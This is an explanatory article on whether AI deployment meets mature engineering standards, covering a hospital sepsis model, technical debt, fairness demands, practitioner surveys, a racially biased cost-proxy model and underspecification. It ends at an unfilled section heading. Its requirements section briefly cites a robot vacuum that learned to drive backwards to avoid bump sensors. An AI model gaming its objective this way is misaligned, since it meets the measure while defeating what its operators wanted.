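# Engineering Practice for Safe AI Deployment and the Demands for Accountability, Transparency, Fairness and Explainability

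## The complaint and the four demands

Engineering practice for AI deployment means the methods by which organisations specify, test, release, monitor and withdraw systems that use artificial intelligence. Critics from software engineering, safety engineering and AI research hold that these methods fall short of what people expect for aircraft, medicines or bridges, although AI systems can also do serious harm. Researchers and governments also demand that systems in use be accountable, transparent, fair and explainable. The critics' complaint is about whether a system works and is safe, while the four demands are about what its makers and operators owe to the people it affects. In practice the two overlap a good deal, because an organisation that never wrote down what its system should do, or cannot tell which version ran on a given day, will struggle to meet any of the four demands.

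### A deployed system and its parts

Sepsis, the organ damage that follows when the body overreacts to an infection, is a leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Electronic health record software from the company Epic includes a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis and warns clinicians. Hundreds of US hospitals have the model. Its second version, which Epic released in November 2022, is a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes, the model trains on each hospital's own data, and its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and earlier procedures.

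Ordinary software around the model fetches those values and shows an alert when the score passes a threshold. The users are the nurses and doctors who see the alert. The operators are the hospital staff who choose the threshold, decide which staff an alert should interrupt and when to silence repeats, and ought to notice if something goes wrong.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluated the model on 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and found an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.82 and 0.92. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model does well by that measure, but the study also found a low positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), a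 heavy load of alerts, and large differences between institutions.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose that 50 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and that the model flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else. That makes 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about seven in ten alerts are wrong. A nurse who sees such alerts all day may stop reading them, but this would not change the AUC.

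This is why the critics insist on a broad meaning of "AI system". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the whole arrangement in use, including the model, the data pipeline, the interface, the logs, the people who review and approve, and the incentives under which they work.

But Epic's model is an odd component because nobody wrote the rule it follows. A programmer could write a sepsis alarm by hand, for example one that alerts when the temperature passes 38 °C and the pulse passes 90. Anyone could read that rule, dispute it and find the line of code that holds it. In a viewpoint for Communications of the ACM, Charles Isbell, Michael Littman and Peter Norvig describe the job of translating wishes into instructions as moving from the programmer to a learning algorithm. The programmer supplies examples of good and bad behaviour and an objective function,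 a formula that measures how far the program falls short, and the algorithm turns these into a program.

The behaviour of a learned component depends on its data, so two hospitals with the same product can have models that behave differently. Retraining on new data may also change a model's behaviour anywhere, so engineers can't isolate and test the changed part as they can after a small patch to written code.

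Freezing a model does not remove its dependence on data. Version 1 of Epic's model had fixed coefficients, yet *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gathers outside evaluations of it with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in how the researchers counted when they evaluated the model. Still, a hospital that relied on the highest figure could have badly overestimated how well the model worked on its own wards.

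### Words that engineers use

A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. An example is "Alert on at least 80 per cent of sepsis cases two hours before a doctor orders antibiotics, with at most three false alerts for each true one." A hospital could test whether its system meets this requirement, whereas "Detect sepsis early" is too vague to check. The difficulty with learned components is saying precisely what one wants. Isbell, Littman and Norvig mention a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, that was instructed to avoid bumping into furniture. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors at the rear.

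Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation checks that those requirements fit the real need. A system can pass one and fail the other. Kroll and colleagues describe a model used in the United States to allocate extra care to high-risk patients. It used the cost of a patient's health care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A check of the cost figures might have found nothing wrong, because the error was in choosing cost as the measure.

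A failure occurs when a component, or the whole system, does not do what its requirements say. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In the hospital, an interruption in the feed of laboratory results is a failure. A ward whose nurses have learned to dismiss alerts is a hazard, even if every component meets its specification. The risk depends on how often a true alert goes unread and how badly the delay harms the patient. Safety engineers distinguish these terms because, as Kroll and colleagues stress, accidents can happen even when no component has failed.

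The provider is the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. Here, Epic is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. European law on AI assigns separate duties to the two roles, but learned components can make these roles harder to separate. In version 1 of the sepsis model, Epic fixed the coefficients. In version 2, Epic supplies the training procedure and the model learns from the hospital's records, so if the model misses patients on one ward, each party can hold the other responsible.

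### The complaint

The complaint took shape among people who build these systems. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014), in *Machine Learning*, drew on their experience at Google to warn that quick successes with learned models create technical debt, the programmers' term for the extra work that shortcuts cause later. They presented the paper at a workshop of the 2014 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), the leading meeting on machine learning. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) presented the argument at the main conference a year later, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*.

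Ali Rahimi, also of Google, made the complaint famous in December 2017, when he and Benjamin Recht received the conference's "test of time" award for an older paper. Rahimi said in the acceptance talk that machine learning had become alchemy, as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that researchers had methods that worked but could not explain why. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes a passage saying that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services, but Rahimi worried that the field had begun to build systems on which much more depended.

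Yann LeCun, then at Facebook and one of the founders of modern neural networks, objected at once. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working devices have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous because it had once led researchers to abandon working neural networks for more than ten years. Nobody could prove that training them would converge, so researchers turned to inferior methods with better proofs.

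Rahimi said afterwards that he did not want theory first. If so, that reply is weaker against him than it would be against someone who did. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical methods are valuable and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers see why things work. He and Recht were more explicit in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They wanted better experiments of the kind physicists run, without slowing invention, and they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

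They also corrected one of their own examples of fragile training. The failure came from a software bug, in which a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. Two other examples still held. In both, changing the order in which a computer added numbers made training produce a very different result. Live Science reports that the following year Rahimi and several colleagues proposed routine remedies, such as removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether the whole still works.

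The two sides disagreed less about research than their tone suggested, and they barely discussed deployment. LeCun's history of invention is good, but a steam engine built before thermodynamics can still have a boiler that should be inspected before people stand near it.

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* with an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots near the heart of the fetus and told the couple that the chance of Down syndrome was now 1 in 20. The test that could settle the question carried a risk of roughly 1 in 300 of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the 1 in 20 figure to a British study from a decade earlier, which had used a lower-resolution machine. He concluded that the newer machine was showing specks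 of noise that the old one could not have shown. When he told the geneticist, she remarked that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived.

The story involves a statistical rule, a change in the data that fed it, and no one whose job was to connect the two. It doesn't involve a neural network. Jordan concluded that society had begun to build large systems out of data, inference and human decisions without the engineering discipline to match, much as people put up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, some of which collapsed. He wanted a new discipline, with its own principles of analysis and design, that would draw on the social sciences as well as computing and statistics.

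The complaint has since widened from the laboratory to the organisation. Ben Shneiderman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, objected in Communications of the ACM to "the current practice of releasing partially tested software", and reported the usual answer that innovation moves too fast for most teams to do otherwise. Kroll and colleagues go further, rejecting the idea that AI is so novel that safety has to be reinvented for it. They find in AI development the same conditions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine, including constant rush, poor communication and incentives to understate risk. Their evidence is case histories, which can show how such conditions lead to disaster but are weaker evidence of how common the conditions are among AI developers.

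### The four demands

The demands have a separate origin at the same 2014 conference. On 12 December, Hardt and Barocas convened a workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, in response to a White House review of "big data" which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it. The questions in NeurIPS's announcement were largely technical: what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would be, how to build classifiers that people can interpret, and how to test an existing classifier against a policy.

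Two years later, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues from this community set out five principles in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. They rejected "The algorithm did it" as an excuse. They asked developers to answer questions about each principle at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and to publish the answers. Diakopoulos and Friedler (2016) presented the five principles to general readers in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*. In 2018 the workshops grew into a conference, now called ACM FAccT, whose first meeting was expected to draw more than 450 people.

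Governments followed in May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It is not legally binding. By its 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed it, according to OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

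By then such lists were plentiful. Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Responsible Engineering* mentions a catalogue of 173 sets of ethics guidelines, nearly all with similar contents. They divide the ground differently, however. The principles of 2016 treat explanation as a part of accountability, while the OECD puts transparency and explainability under one heading. Pulled apart, the four demands come to this:

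- Accountability asks that identifiable people or organisations answer for what a system does and put right the harm it causes.
- Transparency asks that people can find out that a system is in use, what it is for, how its makers built and tested it, and where its limits lie.
- Fairness asks that a system not treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason.
- Explainability asks that someone can learn why the system produced a particular output, in terms that person can understand and use.

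Amsterdam's experience suggests that a system can meet some of these demands without meeting the others. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications to investigate for fraud. It used addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims to give each application a risk score, as Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes. City officials set out to do this responsibly, and they revised the model when tests showed bias. When they then tried it on live applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, as Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) recounts.

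Amsterdam was unusually transparent. It responded to a public records request from journalists by releasing several versions of the model and data on how Smart Check had scored real applicants, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund. The release let outsiders examine the unfairness in detail but did not reduce it.

### Why the matter is pressing in 2026

Smart Check and the sepsis model both produce a score and leave the next step to a person. Many of the AI systems that organisations now deploy are agents, which take the next step themselves. They send messages and make purchases from people's own accounts, and they change files and run code inside company systems. A nurse can dismiss a mistaken sepsis alert, but an agent's mistaken payment has already gone through by the time anyone looks. The general-purpose models behind these agents also have no fixed list of uses, so there may be no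 written requirement against which to judge much of what an agent does.

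## What mature engineering requires and how AI practice compares

Engineers in a mature field do certain things as a matter of routine, whoever happens to be in charge. Six of these routines can serve as criteria for judging AI practice:

- Written requirements: someone draws up the system's requirements before it goes into use.
- Tests tied to requirements: every requirement has a test, so engineers can trace a failed test to the requirement behind it.
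- Change control: engineers record and review each change, and repeat the relevant tests before they release it.
- Stated operating limits: the provider names the conditions under which the system works properly, and operators can notice when they have left those conditions.
- Organised learning from accidents: staff can report failures and near misses without punishment, investigators look for causes, and other organisations hear the results.
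- Enforceable standards: an outside body can keep a system off the market, or order it out of use, if its makers do not comply.

The argument that AI practice is immature depends on three claims: that fields such as aviation and medicine meet these criteria, that AI developers mostly do not, and that people are harmed as a result. All three must be true for the argument to hold, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

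### Which fields meet the criteria

Builders of physical systems often keep a design history file, which records decisions that affect safety. On large construction sites, checklists record changes for comparison with the specification. Aircraft and ships carry data recorders for investigators to read after an accident, and aviation and medicine have schemes that protect staff who report hazards. Kroll and colleagues, who collect these examples, remark that nobody talks about "responsible civil engineering", because civil engineers already work under rules and habits that make safety measures normal.

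Meeting the criteria does not guarantee safety. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence to put it in the 737 MAX, where it worked differently in ways pilots did not know about. Regulators acted late, but after fatal crashes they grounded the whole fleet for well over a year.

A defender of AI developers can rightly object that ordinary software is often built badly too. Programmers' tools automatically keep a complete history of every version, but the reasons for a change end up in scattered notes, if anyone writes them down. Kroll and colleagues find careful tracing from requirements to code only where regulation is heavy, as in medical devices and flight control. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code was still in its system. Sculley and colleagues use that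 loss to warn people who build learned systems, though the failure was in the ordinary code around such systems.

The objection limits the complaint but doesn't refute it. A system that recommends films doesn't need a design history file or the standards of flight control. The comparison with aviation is fair for AI systems that can do serious harm, and the usual habits of software teams are a poor excuse for lower standards there. Sculley and colleagues also point out that perhaps 5 per cent of the code in a mature machine learning system does any learning. The rest moves data in and out, so AI developers have all the old problems of software as well as some new ones.

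### Technical debt in learned systems

One of the new problems Sculley's team described is entanglement. A model mixes all its inputs, so a change in the values of one may change the weight the model should give to every other. The team summarized this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applied the principle to training settings and the choice of data as well as to inputs.

Entanglement between models means that improving one can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on 100 cases, and each gets 10 wrong but no two err on the same case. The majority is then right every time. An engineer improves the first model so that it makes only 8 errors, but the second model also gets those 8 cases wrong. The majority now gets 8 cases wrong, yet a team that tested only the first model would have approved the change.

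Undeclared users of a model's output also cause trouble. Suppose a hospital's bed planners start reading sepsis scores from a log file to forecast demand for intensive care, without telling the team that runs the sepsis model. That team later rescales the score, checks that the alerts still work and releases the update. The bed forecasts go wrong, and neither team knows why. Access controls would prevent this, but without them engineers with a deadline will use whatever signal is easiest to get.

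A model can also depend on data that it hardly needs. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that changes its product numbers and, to ease the transition, keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to the model. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on the products for which it still relied on them. Engineers can find such inputs by removing them one at a time and measuring how much worse the model performs, but they have to do so regularly.

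Feedback loops arise when a model influences the data it later learns from. A sepsis alert might lead a doctor to give antibiotics early, and the patient then never develops clear sepsis. If the hospital retrains the model on its records, the model could learn that such patients were never in danger. Keeping some data free of the model's influence, or making some decisions at random, reduces the problem, but few hospitals would be willing to randomise sepsis care.

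Some feedback loops run between systems that have no software connection. If two investment companies each use a model to trade shares, a bug in one model can move prices and so change how the other trades. Neither company could find this loop by testing its own system.

Sculley and colleagues did not measure how common these problems were, but later researchers have counted a newer kind, which involves prompts. These are the ordinary-language instructions that developers give language models. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses "prompt debt" for prompts that have no owner, tests or documentation. Such prompts often contain phrases whose purpose nobody remembers. *PromptDebt* (2025) searched 93,142 Python files for comments in which programmers admit to shortcuts, and found that prompts were the main source of the admissions specific to language models. The count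 leaves out debt that the programmers failed to notice, which is probably more dangerous.

### Whether the old methods still apply

If learned components behave so differently, it may be a mistake to judge them by the methods of older fields. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, assume that engineers can determine what a system does through how they design and build it. Engineers can only partly do this with learned components. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise argues that engineers can't fully rely on safety arguments that require an understanding of each component.

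Neither work recommends abandoning the older fields. Khlaaf wants formal methods to cover the history of the data as well as the design, and complains that AI researchers have done little to adapt what safety engineers already know.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not a special case, and that the belief in its novelty has led many developers to abandon the traditional practice of writing requirements. Complex machines surprised their makers long before machine learning. On one space shuttle mission, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, a change no specification had allowed for, and the control modules began to interpret the same sensors differently.

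Considering the six criteria separately narrows the disagreement. Novelty weakens the link between requirements and implementation, because nobody can point to the part of a neural network that satisfies a given requirement, and it limits what testing can prove. But a team can record its changes, state its operating limits and investigate its failures without knowing how the model works inside. Kroll and colleagues themselves leave open whether hazard analysis methods need to change for systems that learn from examples. Novelty therefore excuses at most part of the gap, and it doesn't justify skipping the criteria that mainly involve record-keeping and management.

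### What practitioners report

Surveys and interviews can show how far developers do these things. In 2019, Amershi, Begel and colleagues at Microsoft published an early study, *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, based on interviews with 14 employees, most of them in senior roles, and 551 replies to a questionnaire sent to 4,195 people. They found that teams had fitted machine learning into their existing ways of building software, and they named three ways it differed from earlier kinds of software. Data is harder to find, manage and version than code. Adapting a model to a new use takes skills that software teams often lack. Models also do not stay in separate modules, which confirmed at a second company what Sculley's team had said about entanglement.

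Some of the Microsoft teams had good change control. One respondent described tagging every model with the data used to train it, and every dataset with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it. Problems with data still ranked first among the challenges respondents named, whether they had little or much experience with AI.

Amershi and colleagues also built a measure of maturity. They based it loosely on the Capability Maturity Model, which rates an organisation's software processes on five levels, from improvised to deliberately improving. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with six statements about a stage of their work: that the team had goals for it, did it consistently, documented it, automated it, measured it and kept improving it. The average was the team's score for that stage. Respondents also tended to rate higher-scoring teams as more effective, with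 correlations between 0.50 and 0.76 (1 is a perfect correlation). But the maturity scores and effectiveness ratings were both respondents' own opinions, and the researchers had no objective measure to check them against. None of the six statements covered operating limits, accidents or outside standards, so a team could get full marks and still build a dangerous system.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and surveys in 28. Researchers observed and questioned people as they worked in only three studies, and ran controlled experiments in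 only two. Nearly all the evidence in the review therefore comes from practitioners' accounts of their own work.

Developers' accounts changed noticeably around 2023. In earlier studies, they described finding bias by accident, or looking for it only after a public complaint. In later ones, many companies had set procedures for testing fairness, and some teams looked for bias in the data while they were still deciding what problem the model should solve. Practitioners also used to improvise ways of explaining a model to colleagues and customers, but a 2025 study in Germany found companies writing explainability into their formal requirements, partly because regulators and clients wanted it.

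Documentation had often been missing or piecemeal, and few people had an incentive to write it. From 2023 onwards, companies were assigning it to particular staff, and for some of them it counted towards their performance targets. Teams also increasingly kept internal databases of the failures that users reported, which is a first step towards organised learning from accidents. Deng and colleagues note that companies still have no robust way to share such lessons with each other.

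There is real evidence that practice is improving, but it is weaker than it looks because most of the trend comes from comparing different people in different studies. One study in the review avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, which is evidence about attitudes rather than how well their systems worked.

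Practitioners' skill has lagged behind their awareness. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lacked the expertise or training this work needs, even when it was their job. People used fairness toolkits without understanding how the measures differed. Some ran every measure in the toolkit, then picked certain ones to argue that the model was fair. They also misread the output of explanation tools. Generative models have made the problem worse because a fair output is hard to define when the output can be any text.

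The figure counts papers, not companies, and researchers who ask people about their difficulties will hear about difficulties, so it can't show what share of AI developers lack the skills. Still, different teams have reported the same finding for six years, and it would be strange if they had all been misled.

### Why the work gets low priority

More than 120 of the papers also report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than building and launching products. A product team sets the schedule and budget, and the people who test for bias or privacy problems work with whatever time and money are left, which is often enough only for a superficial check. If fixing a problem would cost money or delay the launch, the company's leaders resist. Engineers who could help are busy with the model. Practitioners describe burnout, and some say that colleagues avoid this work because other projects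 have more resources.

Checking models for bias is even harder for small companies than for large technology companies, which have dedicated teams. Founders and engineers at startups told researchers that they knew they should do it, but the pressure to survive left little room for it.

Deng and colleagues list the arguments that practitioners use to get more support. Some practitioners try to reduce the effort involved, and some appeal to the company's reputation and long-term profit. Others point to regulation or to customers who have asked for a more transparent product. The prospect of regulation has led companies to write policies and hire staff even before anyone enforces it. Practitioners also mention a risk in appealing to profit, which is that a company that acts responsibly for profit may do only as much as the public will notice.

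Regulation can also produce empty procedure. Deng and colleagues point to American anti-discrimination law, under which employers set up personnel procedures that courts treated as evidence of good faith, even where the underlying practices stayed the same. They fear that responsible AI committees and checklists could likewise be taken as evidence of good faith without changing practice.

The software industry has solved this kind of problem when it wanted to. Large internet companies keep their services running through site reliability engineering, which Kroll and colleagues offer as a model. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure allowed for a service. A target of 99.9 per cent availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once failures have used up the budget, the company delays new features. Leaders can often overrule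 the delay, but the process deliberately makes this difficult and requires a review afterwards.

The arrangement works because leaders commit themselves before anyone is pressing them to launch, and they are willing to do so because downtime costs the company money. When a model wrongly flags a welfare applicant for fraud, the error costs the model's supplier very little. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, through regulation or similar pressure. This seems right, and it explains why the industry can be casual about bias even though it is so careful about uptime.

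### Building on other people's models

Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern models that predict or classify, and few concern generative AI. The reviewers call for research inside leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose practices may differ from those of older technology companies. Other researchers have begun to study the many developers who do little training themselves and build on models made by others.

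In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers who build software on pre-trained models (models someone else has already trained) and surveyed 86 more. Fourteen of the 18 said they tested their models for safety, but only five described reading up on a model's risks before using it, and only three described examining its training data. But in the survey, 96 per cent rated checking the data behind a pre-trained model as very or extremely important. Although the two groups were different people, there is a clear gap between what developers value and what they do.

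The thoroughness of their testing also varied widely. Some developers combined automatic measures with human review, while others asked the model a few random questions and read the answers. One said that no metric existed to decide whether a model was safe enough, so that developer was in effect testing without a requirement. A small team relied on a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office. Poor documentation from model makers was among the biggest difficulties in the survey, so some of these developers could not have done the early checks properly even if they had tried.

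These problems are more acute for agents. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in use or in pilot trials (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Fifteen of the teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74 per cent relied on people to check the output. Human checking can be reasonable when mistakes are slow to appear. Unlike programmers, who can run tests on their code, the makers of an agent that handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is late or someone loses money.

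Change control was a particular weakness. A deployer can manage its own changes carefully and still have no control over the largest one, the provider's replacement of the model. Teams write their prompts and tests around one model's behavior, so the agent may stop working properly when that model is replaced. One team had to keep old models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

The teams did much better on operating limits. In 68 per cent of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some teams let their agents read data but not alter it, or tested every action in an isolated copy of the system first. Developers chose these restrictions, as a cautious engineer would, because they did not trust the agents to be reliable. Pan and colleagues drew many of their participants from their own professional networks and looked for successful deployments,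 so typical practice may well be worse. We also cannot tell from their data whether developers are as cautious with the personal agents that now send messages and spend money for people.

Newer studies also find problems with testing and model updates. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that updating a model improved their product, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and seven had no explicit evaluation criteria. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) covers people who built agents for software engineering between February and May 2026. They too complained of unreliable evaluations and instability when models changed, although most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, where one would expect the best practice.

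These studies support the claim that AI developers fall short of the criteria, with some exceptions. Requirements and change control are weak, especially where a deployer depends on someone else's model. The agents that researchers have examined often have strict operating limits. Fairness testing and documentation have improved since 2023 in companies that have staff for this work.

### Whether the missing practices cause harm

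Showing that these gaps harm people is much harder. Gao and colleagues came closest when they classified 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. About half, 440, involved an unreliable model, such as a driving system that ran red lights. Harmful, biased or inappropriate output appeared in 283, and 270 involved irresponsible or unintended use, including employers letting software decide on dismissals with no person checking. A report could fall into more than one category.

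Better requirements, tests and operating limits ought to prevent failures like these. But the developers in the interviews may not have built the systems in the database, and Gao and colleagues draw no direct link between the practices and the incidents. The database also does not show how many systems ran without trouble, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate or to compare the rates of careful and careless developers.

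Even that comparison could mislead, because a company with good incident reporting will record more failures than one that never looks, and a simple count would make the careful company seem more dangerous. Researchers would need to measure harm independently of the companies' own records, preferably before and after a company changed its practice. Very little work of this kind exists. Kroll and colleagues, who strongly advocate better practice, say there has been little research into whether even the popular schemes for documenting data and models improve safety.

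The claim about harm is therefore plausible but largely unmeasured. This matters more for some practices than for others. A company deciding whether to pay for an elaborate documentation scheme has good reason to ask for evidence that it prevents harm. Change control needs less such evidence, because a company that keeps no record of its changes cannot find out which ones hurt someone and may repeat them.

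## Specification and testing of learned systems

A sorting program has an exact specification: its output must contain the same items as the input, in order. Nobody can write an equally exact specification for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, which is the main reason engineers train a model on examples instead. Gaps or mistakes in those examples can shape what the model does, and testing it on more examples of the same kind will probably not reveal them.

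### Requirements and hidden assumptions

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that finds out what people need from a system and turns those needs into checkable statements. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies it to machine learning and separates three kinds of statement, using automatic braking as its example. The requirement is what people want to be true in the world, such as that the car does not hit pedestrians. The specification is what the machine must do, such as brake whenever it detects a pedestrian within a set distance. The domain assumptions describe the surroundings, for example that people at a crossing are visible. If the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirement should be met.

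Learned components weaken the argument that a system meets its specification. Engineers cannot check a learned rule against the specification by reading it, and some of the assumptions are hidden in the training data. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training images are adults, for example, the model may depend on an assumption about height that no engineer ever stated.

Bennaceur's team looked for such assumptions by generating scenes in a driving simulator, varying the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of travel as well as the weather. The car failed to brake properly for some children, for some people crossing from left to right, and in some bad weather. Engineers then have to decide how to respond to each failure. They can change the system (for instance, by adding images of children to the training data), restate the requirement, or narrow the conditions in which the car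 may drive. Narrowing the conditions is reasonable for extreme fog, but it would be a poor response to the failures with children, who will cross the road regardless of the car's stated operating conditions.

The search Bennaceur and colleagues use covers only the factors that somebody thought to vary, and only as well as the simulator reproduces them. They do not claim that it finds every failure.

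### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can also meet a specification that is itself wrong, as happened with an American health-care model that used cost as a stand-in for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments. Patients in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile.

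The model predicted cost fairly but was badly biased as a measure of need. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients cost $4,995. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of barriers to getting care and worse treatment or less trust when they got it. The model did not use race as an input, but an accurate prediction of cost was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

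To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are unavailable when a model makes its predictions, so a better model would not necessarily achieve the same change.

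They also trained three new models on the same data by the same method, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The choice of target greatly affected who would get help, although all three models looked reasonable by the usual measures of accuracy.

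Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little of this. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with an expected 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Deployers should therefore be cautious about relying on human review to catch an error in the target.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a framework for trustworthy implementation, cautions that the finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer has largely addressed the concern about a single centre by repeating the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to replace cost as the prediction target with an index combining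 health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The fix took little work because the inputs and training method stayed the same, but finding the problem required comparing the scores with a measure of illness that the model had not been trained to predict.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Choosing the right target does not fully determine how the model will behave. Developers usually hold out a random part of their data for testing and train the model on the rest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that many different models can do equally well on such a test. They call a training process underspecified when it could produce any of several models that do equally well on the test but would behave differently on other data.

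One of their examples is forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks. If each infected person infects 0.3 others per day and stays infectious for 5 days, infections grow at a daily rate of 0.3 − 1/5 = 0.1. If each person infects 0.2 others per day and stays infectious for 10 days, the rate is 0.2 − 1/10, which is also 0.1. The early data fit both versions equally well, and more data from the same weeks would not help anyone choose between them. Yet in the standard model of an epidemic, about 6 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 15 per cent in the second.

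The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour's team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, identical except for the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting values. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

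The fall in average accuracy is a familiar effect of distribution shift, a difference between the training or test data and the data in use. Underspecification explains the spread between copies. Copies of a much larger image model varied less than copies of the small one on pixelated images but more when the researchers reduced the contrast, so scale did not remove the problem.

Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease showed a similar pattern. They differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. This evidence is weaker because it includes only 287 images from the new camera, but a clinic could realistically switch to a new type of camera.

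Underspecification and flawed data need different remedies. In another study that the paper mentions, a skin-cancer model relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse, and the developers needed different data. When the problem is only underspecification, a model that behaves well may be among those with equal scores, and developers need further tests to find it.

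A tester can score groups of patients separately, change the data in a known way (for instance by using another camera), or alter one input detail that should not affect the output and check whether it does. D'Amour and colleagues call these stress tests. The results apply only to the trained model that was tested. A hospital that retrains its model with the same method has to repeat the tests, even if the overall score stays the same.

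### Moving a model to another hospital

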